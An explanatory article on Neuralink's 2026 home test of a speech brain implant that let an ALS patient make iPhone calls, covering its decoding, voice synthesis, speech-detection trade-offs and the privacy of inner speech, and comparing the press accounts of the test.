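# Neuralink's home test of brain-implant speech in iPhone calls

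## What was tested in October 2026, and on whom

In the autumn of 2026 Kenneth Shock, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), called his wife on an iPhone and talked with her without speaking aloud. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, including those used for speech. An implant in Shock's brain recorded the activity that goes with saying words. Software turned that activity into words and then a synthetic voice, which a phone app sent straight into the call. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or sound. A speech BCI decodes the words a person is trying to say or imagines saying.

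The N1 implant, made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, is wireless and records through about 1,000 electrodes on thin, flexible threads. Shock has his as a participant in the VOICE trial, Neuralink's early feasibility study of the implant for people who have lost the ability to communicate by speech. Bloom is the company's experimental app for running the speech BCI from a phone. Neuralink's engineers built the link between Bloom and the iPhone's calls during a 72-hour visit to Shock's home, which the company described on 29 October 2026.

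Shock and his wife first got to know each other by phone, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*. The longest retelling of the call is in *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. In that version, Shock dialled as soon as the engineers had the link working, his wife laughed at the other end, and the two teased each other while the engineers watched.

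Küstür (2026) pointed out in *Neuralink, implantla üretilen sesi iPhone aramalarına taşıdı* that Neuralink's posts about the visit contain no measurements of accuracy, long-term reliability or latency (the delay between the user's attempt to speak and the listener hearing it). The user's wife was also about the easiest listener he could have had. She knows how he talks and what he is likely to say, and she would presumably forgive a long pause that might make a stranger hang up. The call is therefore good evidence that the whole system, from implant to earpiece, can carry a conversation, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work for a call to, say, a pharmacy.

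### The 72 hours

Neuralink called the visit a hackathon, a short, intense stretch of building things. The stated aim was to prototype as many features as possible for communicating "with thought". According to Antipov, the engineers watched how Shock used the system in daily life, took comments from him and his family, and changed the software on the spot. 凤凰网 added that the engineers lived in the house for the three days and that Shock made his call with code they had written that morning.

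One prototype, neural voice activity detection, is software that uses brain signals alone to detect when the user is trying to speak. Another was a live display that showed Shock the strength and spread of the signals his implant was picking up. Saying "Hey Neuralink" in the mind, followed by a task, started Grok, an AI agent that then carried out the task on a computer. Bloom gained the call link, with an optional greeting to tell the other person that the caller uses a communication aid. The prototypes for the rest of the phone were a keyboard for dictating into any app, a quicker way to correct wrong words, and a control for starting to speak from the lock screen.

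凤凰网 reported eight prototypes, while Küstür found five headings in Neuralink's posts. The two counts probably group the items differently, since the keyboard, the corrections and the lock-screen control can all be counted as phone features. 凤凰网 also described Shock ordering a coffee at a café through Bloom.

Some of this work took place before and after the three-day visit. Neuralink had already been developing Bloom for several months, according to Küstür, who read the posts as describing better software for an existing system rather than announcing a new device. Shock had been producing words with the implant since early in the year. Antipov reported that the engineers made and tried out most of the new features in the house but kept refining some of them in the following weeks. The recordings of the keyboard, the editing tool and the lock-screen control reportedly show those later versions,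 not what the engineers had finished in three days. But Shock made the call during the visit with the first working version, if 凤凰网 has the order of events right.

Neuralink said only that its engineers had visited "recently", and 凤凰网 placed the visit a few days before the announcement. That doesn't fit with the weeks of later refinements unless they were still going on when the company published. The visit may well have taken place in early October or even in September, and 29 October is reliable only as the date of the announcement.

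Nearly every public detail of the visit comes from Neuralink's own posts and video. The press accounts differ mostly in how much they add. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, briefly reported a three-day hackathon, a successful test of the Grok command on a patient, an end to the button presses, and clear sound for the person at the other end of a call. 凤凰网 added much more, including a claim that the new detection software starts decoding within milliseconds, a figure Neuralink did not publish. Details that appear only in 凤凰网, such as the morning's code, are plausible but unconfirmed.

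### Kenneth Shock

Neuralink's opening post did not name the man its engineers had visited. 凤凰网 gave his first name and the label P21, presumably his number among everyone who has received an implant in any of Neuralink's trials. He became the VOICE trial's second participant when surgeons implanted his N1 in January 2026, according to both InsideSeek's *Neuralink VOICE Trial* (2026) and Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again in His Own Voice*.

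Sources disagree about when Shock was diagnosed. InsideSeek dated the diagnosis to 2024, while Basenor, a shop's blog, gave 2024 in one place and 2020 in another. 凤凰网 wrote that he had lived with the diagnosis for seven years, which would put it in about 2019. InsideSeek also wrote that his voice began to change during the pandemic, so the most likely explanation for the 2020 date is that somebody mistook the year of his first symptoms for the year of his diagnosis. This is a reasonable guess from weak sources, and it does not explain 凤凰网's figure.

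The accounts also differ on how much speech he had left when Neuralink first showed him to the public, in a video that ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* dates to 24 March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Brain Chip Breakthrough* (2026) described a man who could no longer talk. Basenor's *Neuralink VOICE Trial*, which covers the same video, described "four years of silence". That silence would have begun in 2022, two years before the most likely date of his diagnosis.

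It also fits poorly with how he learned to use the implant. Within about a month, he went from mouthing and voicing the words as well as he could, to deliberately mouthing them without sound, to only thinking about speaking. The first stage required some remaining voice. Shock's speech in early 2026 was therefore probably badly impaired, perhaps to the point that strangers could not understand it, but not gone.

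Shock could practise speaking aloud, then silently, then in his head, with each stage leading into the next. Someone who has already lost all movement of the mouth has to start with the last stage. The trial is also meant for such people, and Shock's success doesn't show how quickly the same method would work for them.

In September 2026 Neuralink showed a participant telling his partner "I love you" through the implant. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) identified him as Terry, the third participant in the VOICE trial, who, like Shock, has ALS. *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (The News International, 2026) wrongly named him as Kenneth Shock. Shock's demonstrations were the March video and the October call.

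### How ALS takes speech away

To say a word, the brain has to move the lips, tongue, jaw, soft palate and larynx, and control the breath, all within fractions of a second. The commands start in the motor cortex, the strip of the brain's surface that controls movement. They travel to a second set of nerve cells in the brainstem and spinal cord, which drive the muscles. ALS kills these nerve cells, called motor neurons. As they die, the muscles weaken and waste, and speech becomes slurred and slow, a condition called dysarthria. When a person can no longer produce intelligible speech, the condition is called anarthria.

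Casey Harrell, who takes part in a different speech BCI trial, became paralysed and lost his speech, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). The loss took about five years. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* reports that by July 2023, when he was 45, his disease had gradually paralysed him and he could no longer speak to his four-year-old daughter.

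Through all this, a person can usually still choose words and form sentences. The motor cortex also keeps sending commands to the mouth, even when the muscles no longer respond. A speech BCI records these commands near their source, bypassing the damaged route to the muscles. TechYes' *Neuralink bcis bet* points out that BCIs for speech and for moving a cursor rest on the same neuroscience. Both detect which muscle the user is trying to move, whether in the tongue or a finger. The implant picks up commands for making sounds, and most of what passes through a person's mind never becomes such a command, so "mind reading" is the wrong description.

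ALS also attacks neurons in the motor cortex. The commands for speech survive after a patient loses the ability to speak, but they may weaken over the patient's lifetime.

### What people use instead

People who lose their speech already have several ways to communicate, and the call to Shock's wife is easiest to understand in comparison with them. The oldest is the letter board, a card or clear plastic sheet printed with the alphabet. The user looks at a letter, or blinks when a helper reaches the right one, and the helper reads the message out. The board costs almost nothing and needs no battery, but it is slow, typically a few words a minute, and on the telephone it works only if the helper does the talking.

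Eye-gaze typing replaces the helper with a camera. It tracks where the user is looking on a screen, the user picks letters by resting their gaze on them, and a computer speaks the finished text. Users typically write around ten words a minute, and practised users with good word prediction may reach about twenty. The camera needs a clear view of the eyes, and strong light can interfere with that. RoboHorizon's *Grok Finishes His Sentences, Neuralink Reads His Mind* (2025) quotes the wife of Brad, another man with ALS who has a Neuralink implant, as saying that he had no means of communication outside on a sunny day.

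People who know they are losing their speech can record phrases to play back later, or record enough speech for software to build a synthetic copy of their voice. Recorded phrases play immediately, but the user is limited to what they thought to record years earlier. The synthetic voice can say anything the user types, so its speed depends on how fast they type. A BCI can also use such recordings. Basenor reported that the voice Shock used in the spring came from recordings made before his diagnosis.

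According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, existing devices can be slow, have a small vocabulary, or depend on some movement of the hands, face or eyes. Slowness probably harms conversation the most. English speakers talk at very roughly 150 words a minute, so a fifteen-word sentence takes about six seconds. At ten words a minute, it takes a minute and a half. By then the other person has usually moved on or started guessing, and many users end up answering questions more than raising subjects themselves.

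### What counts as speech, and how to score it

Shock's first two stages of training used attempted speech, which means trying to speak, whether or not the muscles produce any sound. The third used imagined speech, which means saying words in the mind without trying to move the mouth.

A paralysed person who is trying to say a word may look just like one who is only thinking it, and the press tends to call both "thought". Antipov linked the October system to signals that accompany attempts to pronounce words, but also wrote of saying them mentally. Küstür described the live display as a way to find out which intended or imagined actions give the stronger signal, which suggests that Shock and the engineers were still comparing methods. Nobody has said which method Shock used to talk to his wife. 凤凰网 reported that he didn't open his mouth, which is consistent with either method.

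A decoder is the trained model that turns recorded brain signals into phonemes, words or sound. It usually identifies phonemes first, which are the basic sounds that make up words. "Bat" and "pat", for example, differ by one phoneme. English has about forty phonemes, so a decoder that learns to recognize them can cover an enormous vocabulary.

Two numbers then describe how well the system does. Words per minute is the number of words produced divided by the time taken. The catch is in what the time includes. A rate that leaves out the pauses for fixing mistakes can look far better than the conversation felt. Word error rate compares what came out with what the user meant to say:

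word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words intended

Suppose a user means to say "call me when you get to the station" and the system produces "please call me when you got to station". Adding "please", replacing "get" with "got" and dropping "the" makes three errors against eight intended words, or 37.5%, although any listener would understand the message. The measure can also understate a mistake. If "I can't come" comes out as "I can come", only one word is wrong, but the listener understands the opposite of what the user meant.

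Neuralink published figures of this kind on 28 October, the day before it described the visit. One VOICE participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) puts the error rate at about one wrong word in 17. At 75 words a minute, that is four or five errors a minute. If errors fell at random, a little over half of ten-word sentences would contain no errors. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

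Seventy-five words a minute is about half the pace of ordinary talk and several times the pace of eye-gaze typing. Neuralink did not name the participant, and 凤凰网 noted that the company had not said what task the person was doing, how well text and spoken output each performed, or whether the result held up over time. The figures therefore can't be assumed to describe Shock's call.

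## Turning attempted speech into words and a voice

ForkLog reported in March that Neuralink's software decodes phonemes from Shock's brain signals, joins them into words and plays the words in his original voice. According to Antipov, the October call also produced text first, then speech from that text. Neuralink has described these steps only in general terms. The best-documented system of this kind was built by researchers at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) for Casey Harrell. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes how it works.

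### From spikes to likely sounds

Nerve cells signal to each other with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode picks up spikes from the few cells nearest its tip, along with background noise from cells further away. Harrell's surgeons put four small grids of 64 electrodes each into the left ventral precentral gyrus, the lower part of the motor cortex, which controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Shock's implant has about four times as many electrodes. The extra electrodes help only if they lie close to active cells, because elsewhere they add little except noise.

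A thousand electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times a second at ten bits a sample, would produce about 200 million bits a second, far more than a small, low-power radio under the scalp can send. A wireless implant therefore has to shrink the recording first, usually to a count of the spikes at each electrode in each short slice of time, or bin. Bins are commonly 20 milliseconds long. A cell that fires 50 times a second averages one spike per bin, but any particular bin may well contain none or two. This makes one electrode close to useless on its own, so the decoder has to find patterns across hundreds of electrodes and many bins.

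The counts go into a neural network, a program with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training until its outputs match known examples. Every 80 milliseconds, Harrell's network produces a set of probabilities, one for each English phoneme. Decoders of this type usually add one for "no new sound". At 75 words a minute, a word takes 800 milliseconds, so the network produces about ten sets for perhaps four phonemes. The software then merges neighbouring sets that stand for the same sound.

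Some pairs of sounds, such as K and G, are much harder to tell apart than others. A speaker makes both by raising the back of the tongue to the soft palate, and the main difference is whether the vocal folds vibrate. The motor cortex presumably sends very similar commands for both, so the network will often split its probability between them.

### How the language model picks the words

Suppose that a user tries to say "bring my coat" and that "bring my" comes through clearly. For the last word, the network might produce these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

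| Sound the user intended | Most probable phoneme | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| K | G, 0.55 | K, 0.40 |
| long O | long O, 0.80 | OO, 0.10 |
| T | T, 0.70 | D, 0.25 |

Taking the most probable phoneme at each position gives "goat". Multiplying the phoneme probabilities gives 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.308 for "goat", 0.224 for "coat" and 0.080 for "code", so "goat" is the most likely word based on the sounds alone.

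The next step brings in a language model, a program that estimates from a huge amount of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it. After "bring my", it might give "coat" a probability of 0.02, "code" 0.0005 and "goat" 0.0002. The software combines the two kinds of evidence:

score = match with the sounds × probability of the word in its context

- coat: 0.224 × 0.02 = 0.00448
- goat: 0.308 × 0.0002 = 0.00006
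- code: 0.080 × 0.0005 = 0.00004

The odds now favor "coat" by more than 70 to 1, even though the network got the first sound wrong. Francis Willett, who co-directs a Stanford laboratory for neural prosthetics, described the effect in Freethink's *Paralyzed woman able to speak again, thanks to brain-avatar interface*: "If some phonemes were wrongly interpreted, it can still take a good guess."

Now suppose the user keeps goats and tries to say "bring my goat". This time the signal is excellent, with G at 0.95 and K at 0.04. "Goat" scores 0.532 × 0.0002, or about 0.0001. "Coat" scores 0.0224 × 0.02, or about 0.0004, and wins again. The voice says "bring my coat", and the listener has no reason to doubt it. In this example the language model gives "coat" a hundred times the probability of "goat", so the brain signal would have to favour G over K by more than a hundred to one for the right word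 to come out.

The language model improves ordinary sentences a lot but can make unusual ones worse. It may get surnames, pets' names, drug names and private jokes wrong, and a couple teasing each other on the phone probably use many of these. Developers can reduce the problem by adding the user's own names and favourite words to the model. They can also give the model less weight relative to the brain signal, but this lets more garbled words through.

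Speech decoders keep several candidate sentences at once, because a later word can change which earlier word makes sense. Harrell's system passes the phonemes through a series of language models and shows him words on a screen while he is still trying to speak. A word on such a screen may change when the next one appears.

This approach has improved quickly. The first decoder to work for a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American. A Stanford system described in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) decoded 62 words a minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary, but got about one word in four wrong. Harrell's system, with the same size of vocabulary, got 97.5% of words right over more than eight months, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.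 If errors fell at random, about one ten-word sentence in fifteen would be fully correct at the Stanford system's error rate, compared with more than three in four at Harrell's. The accuracy of Harrell's system later passed 99% in controlled tests, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026).

### A copy of the old voice

Once the software has determined the words, a text-to-speech program reads them aloud. Harrell's program speaks at the end of each sentence, in a voice that sounds like his did before ALS. Yehya explained in the University of California's account of the work that the researchers trained it on existing recordings of him. Shock's synthetic voice also comes from old recordings.

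Voice cloning works because much of what makes a voice recognisable, such as its pitch range and accent, stays the same whatever the person says. Developers first train a program on many speakers so that it can turn any text into speech. The program then only has to adapt to one more voice, which modern software can do with a few minutes of clear audio of that person. Old home videos or voicemails may be enough for someone who never made recordings for this purpose.

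At 75 words a minute, a fifteen-word sentence takes 12 seconds, and if the system waits for the end of the sentence before speaking, the listener hears nothing until then. In the spring, TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds* reported that Shock's whole process took "a few seconds" and that Neuralink was aiming for real time. The system could have taken a few seconds because the sentences were short or because it began speaking before they were complete. Neuralink has not said which method Shock used on the phone.

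The text also leaves out how the user meant the sentence to sound. "I never said she stole my money" has seven meanings, depending on which word is stressed. A text-to-speech program has to choose an intonation that suits the words and punctuation. Its choice is usually reasonable, but a joke can easily come out as a plain statement.

### How Shock trained his decoder

A decoder learns from examples with known answers. The user sees a sentence on a screen and tries to say it, and the software stores the brain activity together with the sentence's phonemes. Training then adjusts the network over thousands of small steps so that it assigns higher probabilities to the right phonemes.

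Harrell needed little practice. After 30 minutes of training in the first session, his system reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary, according to Yehya. With another 1.4 hours of data, it reached about 90% accuracy with the full 125,000-word vocabulary. The researchers also kept updating the decoder as he used it. Ann Johnson, a woman with paralysis in a study led from UC San Francisco (UCSF), by contrast spent weeks repeating phrases, Freethink reported. Her electrodes were on the surface of her brain instead of in it, and the difference in recordings may explain some of the extra work, though the decoders were different too.

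Shock's progression from speaking aloud to silent mouthing to imagined speech makes sense because he still has some voice. When he speaks aloud, a microphone can record when each sound starts and stops, even if his speech is slurred. That timing helps match each stretch of brain activity to the right phoneme. When he mouths words silently, a camera could still show roughly when his lips move. When he only imagines speaking, there is nothing to see or hear, so the engineers know which sentence he was supposed to think but not exactly when he reached each word. A decoder from an earlier stage can give a first estimate of the timing if the brain activity is similar enough.

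*Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it would be. The study recorded from two people with implants while they attempted mimed, whispered, normal and loud speech. Their neurons fired very differently in these modes, but the activity that distinguished the modes was largely separate from the activity that distinguished the phonemes. If Shock's brain works the same way, a decoder trained on his spoken words could reuse much of what it had learned about his phonemes when he began to mouth words. It would still need new examples to adjust to the differences.

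The study did not cover the final step, from attempted to imagined speech. Researchers at Stanford studied whether a BCI could work from imagined speech alone (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Imagined speech generally produces motor cortex activity that is similar to that of attempted speech but weaker. The weaker signal makes the decoded phonemes less certain, so the output depends more on the language model. People may still prefer imagined speech, because attempting to speak with failing muscles is tiring and can produce distracting noises.

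Shock could still move his mouth when he trained, so a decoder that worked without any movement must have used either imagined speech or attempts that he held back before they reached his muscles. The two may overlap, and a person who has learned to "say" words so that a decoder picks them up well may not be able to describe what he is doing.

### A live picture of the signals

The live display from the home visit let Shock try different ways of "speaking" in his head and see at once which produced the most activity, according to 凤凰网. For instance, he might imagine the sound of a sentence, then the feeling of his tongue and lips forming it, and compare the activity each produced. Neuralink hasn't said which ways he tried or which one worked best.

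People normally adjust their speech by hearing it and feeling their mouths move. Someone who only imagines a word gets neither kind of feedback, and today's speech BCIs don't stimulate the brain to replace it. Without the display, Shock would learn that an attempt had gone badly only when the wrong words appeared, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was a weak signal or a language model error. The display lets him distinguish the two. 凤凰网 compared it to neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it.

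The strongest activity isn't always the most useful, however, because a decoder needs the activity for K to differ from the activity for G. If a certain way of "speaking" raised the firing at every electrode by the same amount for every sound, the display would show more activity, but the phonemes would be no easier to tell apart. Stronger signals help when they raise the differences between sounds above the background noise, which is presumably what the engineers hoped for.

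A new technique could also lower the decoder's accuracy until engineers retrained it on new examples, because it was trained on the way Shock used to "speak". A fair test would compare word error rates for the old and new methods, retraining the decoder for each. Neuralink has published no such comparison. Antipov wrote only that the developers expect to use the feedback to improve their algorithms.

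### Turning brain activity straight into sound

Neuralink's ultimate goal is to decode the intention to speak directly into a voice, according to hi-tech.ua's *Neuralink voiced the thoughts of a person who cannot speak*. In a direct system, the network turns the latest brain activity into features of a sound, and a program immediately builds the sound wave from them, without having to wait for finished text. Two research teams published such systems in 2025.

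Maitreyee Wairagkar and her colleagues at UC Davis reported in *Nature* that they tested their system with Harrell, using the 256 electrodes he already had. To train the network, they had to match his brain activity with clear speech, which he could no longer produce. Wairagkar told UC Davis that the main barrier had been not knowing exactly when and how a person who has lost their speech is trying to speak. The team therefore generated synthetic recordings of the sentences he was attempting, aligned them in time with his brain activity, and trained the network to reproduce them.

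The finished system turned brain signals into sound in about 10 milliseconds, according to *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*. Another published figure is 25 milliseconds, which probably includes the time needed to play the sound. The 2026 review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* pointed out that either delay is short enough for Harrell to hear and adjust his new voice as he speaks. The delay matters because healthy people tend to stumble over their words when they hear themselves about a fifth of a second late.

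Harrell could also produce made-up words and noises such as "hmm" and "eww", which a decoder limited to dictionary words might turn into other words. He could raise his pitch to ask a question, stress different words in the sentence about the stolen money, and sing short melodies with three notes. Naddaf (2025) reported that earlier BCIs had produced only monotone speech.

People found the voice hard to understand, though. They did very well at matching recordings to sentences on a short list, but when they had to write down what they heard without a list, they got 43.75% of the words wrong. That was still much better than with Harrell's unaided speech, of which listeners understood about 4%. Sergey Stavisky, a senior author of the study, called the system a proof of concept and said it was not ready for open-ended conversation.

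The text-first system got 97.5% of words right with the same man and the same electrodes. That test scored the decoder's text, while the other scored what listeners could understand, but such a large gap probably comes more from the design than from the quality of the brain signals. A text-first system can use the rest of the sentence to choose between "coat" and "goat", but a direct system has to make a sound at once. When K and G are almost equally likely, that sound may be somewhere between the two.

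The listener then has to work out unclear words from context, as a language model would, which is easier for the speaker's wife than for a stranger. An advantage of direct synthesis is that listeners can hear when a word is garbled and ask again, whereas a text-first system can say the wrong word clearly.

The other 2025 study, *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, came from UC Berkeley and UCSF and appeared in *Nature Neuroscience*. Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues worked with a woman who had severe paralysis and anarthria after a stroke. Their electrodes lay on the surface of her brain. A neural network decoded her attempts to speak in steps of 80 milliseconds and produced speech continuously in a copy of her voice from before the stroke. The first sound came within about a second of the start of her attempt, while the group's earlier system had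 taken about eight seconds to produce a sentence.

A one-second delay is far longer than the delay at UC Davis, but it is near the length of an ordinary pause in conversation. It also gives the network more brain activity to use before it produces a sound. The study's abstract describes the speech as fluent and intelligible but gives no error rate to compare directly with the 43.75% at UC Davis. Speaking sooner did not by itself give the woman control over her intonation. The researchers were still working on tone, pitch and loudness, according to Ellery, who wrote the University of California's account.

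Littlejohn and colleagues' method also worked with recordings from single neurons and from muscles. The single-neuron result matters for Neuralink because the N1's threads enter the brain and record spikes. A company whose decoder produces text first could probably try streaming speech through the same implant, without another operation.

Text-first systems can recover some expression too. The researchers who studied loudness added a second decoder to a text-first system to match the output's volume to how loudly the person was trying to speak. This decoder was right 94% of the time in live use. They could also predict the intended mode or loudness with 80% accuracy from activity 640 milliseconds before speech began in one participant and 270 milliseconds before in the other, so a synthesiser could set its volume before the first word. Pitch and stress are harder because they change within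 a sentence, but the same approach might work for them if the synthesiser didn't have to wait for the end of the sentence.

For phone calls today, decoding attempted speech into text first is the better choice. Long pauses are annoying and a flat voice spoils some jokes, but a listener who misses nearly half the words can't follow the conversation. Direct synthesis would become more attractive if its error rate fell to about one word in ten, particularly for people who care more about interrupting, laughing and responding quickly than about getting every word right.

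### What Neuralink has not published

Peer-reviewed data on Neuralink's speech system were still pending in September, according to Myle in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. The company has not published how many of Shock's electrodes pick up useful speech signals, how long its time bins are or what type of network finds the phonemes. It also has not said how many hours he spent training the decoder, how much old audio it used to recreate his voice, or how much of the delay comes from decoding and how much from speaking.

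The missing details about the language model probably matter most. Neuralink's 5.8% error rate could come from a very good brain signal, or from a mediocre signal and a strong language model working on predictable sentences. Both would produce similar results in a test with everyday phrases, but the second would make more errors when the user tried to say something unusual.

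## Detecting when the user means to speak

凤凰网 reported that before the October visit, Shock had to press a button to start the decoder and press it again when he had finished. A decoder that ran all the time would process all motor cortex activity as possible speech, so the button marked where speech started and stopped. But ALS usually weakens the hands as well as the mouth, and a user who can't press the button can't start a sentence. Short replies also become hard work, since even "yes" takes two presses, and the conversation may have moved on before the user can make the first one.

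Neural voice activity detection replaces both presses. Neuralink has not described its algorithm, but university researchers have published detectors that do the same job.

### How a detector opens and closes

*Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech detector built at UCSF for a man and a woman who had lost intelligible speech after strokes. Their electrodes lay on the surface of the brain. Two hundred times a second, a neural network estimated the probabilities of silence, preparing to speak, speaking, listening and reading. The software averaged the probability of speaking over a short stretch so that one noisy moment couldn't start the decoder. If the average stayed above a threshold for half a second, the software marked the start of an attempt to speak, and if it stayed below for half a second,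 the software marked the end.

Those half-second waits are a compromise. If the wait at the start is very short, the system mistakes brief bursts of noise for speech. A very short wait at the end lets a pause to find a word cut the sentence in two, and the language model then lacks the context to tell "coat" from "goat". A long wait at the end delays the voice if the system speaks whole sentences.

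The wait at the start need not cut off the user's first word, because the software can keep the last few seconds of brain activity in memory. When the UCSF detector detected an attempt to speak, it passed on a recording that began half a second or one second before the start it had identified. The man could still make sounds, so the researchers could check the timing against his voice. The detector typically placed the start 0.14 seconds after the sound began and the end 0.89 seconds after it stopped.

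A detector also needs training examples that show when the person was speaking. Shock's remaining voice could supply them, but many people who need a speech BCI make no sound. In *Real-time detection of spoken speech from unlabeled ECoG signals*, Angrick, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem with a 62-year-old man whose speech was mostly unintelligible because of ALS. He read single words from a screen, with pauses between them, and a program sorted his brain activity into two groups without using the microphone. He was silent for most of each session, so the researchers assumed that the group with the shorter stretches was speech and trained a detector on those labels.

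The method's timing differed from the audio by a median of about 530 milliseconds. That is more than half a word at 75 words a minute, but probably close enough to start a decoder that keeps the last second in memory. The detector took 10 milliseconds to compute each result. 凤凰网's claim that Neuralink's version reacts within milliseconds may refer to this kind of computing time, since collecting enough evidence that a person has started to speak takes longer.

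### Missed starts and false starts

A missed start happens when the user tries to speak and the decoder doesn't start. A false start happens when the decoder starts although the user isn't trying to speak. Raising the detection threshold produces more missed starts and fewer false ones. Better signals or a better network can reduce both, but someone still has to choose how to balance the two errors for any given detector.

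The choice depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the probability that the user is trying to speak, opening the decoder makes sense when *p* × (cost of a missed start) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false start). This gives:

threshold = cost of a false start ÷ (cost of a false start + cost of a missed start)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false start is three times as bad, it is 0.75. (This works only if the network's probabilities are honest, and neural networks are often overconfident, so engineers have to check them against real use.)

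If the system misses the user's attempt to speak on a phone call, the other person hears silence, and a stranger may hang up. When the phone is lying on the table during dinner, detecting speech the user didn't intend is the worse error. Bloom could reasonably use a lower detection threshold during calls than at other times.

In a laboratory task, a cue on the screen usually tells the user when to speak. At home there are no cues, and as *Iterative alignment discovery of speech-associated neural activity* pointed out, a detector has to find attempts in unconstrained stretches of time. Most of a day consists of not trying to speak, so even a low rate of false starts adds up. Suppose that a user is awake for 16 hours, spends two of them in conversation and makes 400 attempts to speak. That leaves 14 hours, or 840 minutes, in which any opening is a mistake. All the rates in this table are assumed,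 not measured:

| Threshold | False starts per minute | False starts per day | Share of attempts missed | Missed attempts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 168 | 1% | 4 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 42 | 3% | 12 |
| High | 0.005 | 4 | 10% | 40 |

The medium setting makes one false start every 20 minutes, which would seem very good in a ten-minute demonstration but adds up to 42 over the day. The high setting cuts false starts to four, but the user has to repeat himself 40 times.

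A false start would not always produce a spoken word, because the decoder may find no phonemes in the signal and output nothing. But a language model turns uncertain sounds into likely words, so some of the noise would come out as ordinary English. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, warned that caregivers may start to disregard a BCI that does this too often.

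Schippers and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the user listens. They recorded brain activity from five people with normal speech who had electrodes on the brain for epilepsy treatment, and trained a classifier to distinguish speaking or miming syllables from rest. When tested on brain activity recorded while the same people watched and heard a woman say the syllables, the classifier could misclassify hearing as speaking. This matters for phone calls because the user spends perhaps half the time listening.

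The problem looks fixable. Schippers and colleagues found that a classifier trained on hearing, speaking and rest could tell the three apart with high accuracy. Silva and colleagues tested a similar fix in live use. They trained the woman's detector on examples of listening and reading, and the man's on listening. They also added a network that checked about four seconds of activity before accepting an attempt. The system caught 95.6% of the man's attempts to speak and 98.0% of the woman's, and made no false starts during 63.2 minutes of listening to podcasts and reading articles. When the researchers reran the long recordings without these safeguards, false starts came as often as every 27 seconds for the woman and every three minutes for the man.

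The full system's only false start came when the man laughed. One error is a good result given that he made 31 involuntary sounds during the tests, but a couple joking on the phone would laugh a lot, which could cause more false starts.

The system gave up speed for these results, waiting three seconds or more after each detected start before choosing a word from a list of only ten. The word classifier needed most of that time anyway, but a detector for fluent conversation has to decide sooner, with less evidence. The test was also short. Zero false starts in 63 minutes is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost three an hour, or about 40 in the 14 quiet hours of the example.

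Neuralink has published no error rates for its own detector. Küstür noted that the company's posts also leave out how its performance varies between users. A useful report would give false starts per hour with the television on and with other people talking, and the share of attempts missed in the same hours. Both figures are needed because a detector that never triggers would make no false starts but miss every attempt.

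### Could private thoughts be spoken aloud?

Many people talk to themselves in their heads, and a user might well worry that the phone will say those words out loud. The Stanford-led team that studied imagined speech examined this risk in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025). The four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Three could still make sounds, but strangers couldn't understand them, and one could move only his eyes.

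Imagined and attempted speech produce similar activity in the motor cortex, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance in the three people tested. Even if a user always tries to move his mouth when he wants to talk, a decoder could still pick up sentences he only imagines.

The researchers then looked for words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine. One woman had to remember a sequence of three arrows and move a joystick in those directions. Using activity in her speech area, the team could identify each arrow's direction better than chance, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The effect disappeared when she had to remember a single arrow or a drawn line, which don't call for words. It was weaker in a second participant.

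Two participants also counted coloured shapes in a grid. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. This was a leak of private speech, but the researchers had made it easy to find by ruling out every other word. With the ordinary 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for one person and 2.0 for the other, although each grid contained at least ten shapes.

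Open-ended thinking was harder still. The researchers asked the same two people to think about, for example, a favourite film quote, and sometimes to clear their minds. For the verbal prompts, the decoder produced an average of 22 words for one participant and nine for the other, mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team did not publish the output, partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts and partly to protect their privacy. Even when participants were asked to clear their minds, the decoder produced about five or six words per trial. Without a good detector, a speech BCI may therefore produce nonsense while its user is thinking of nothing in particular.

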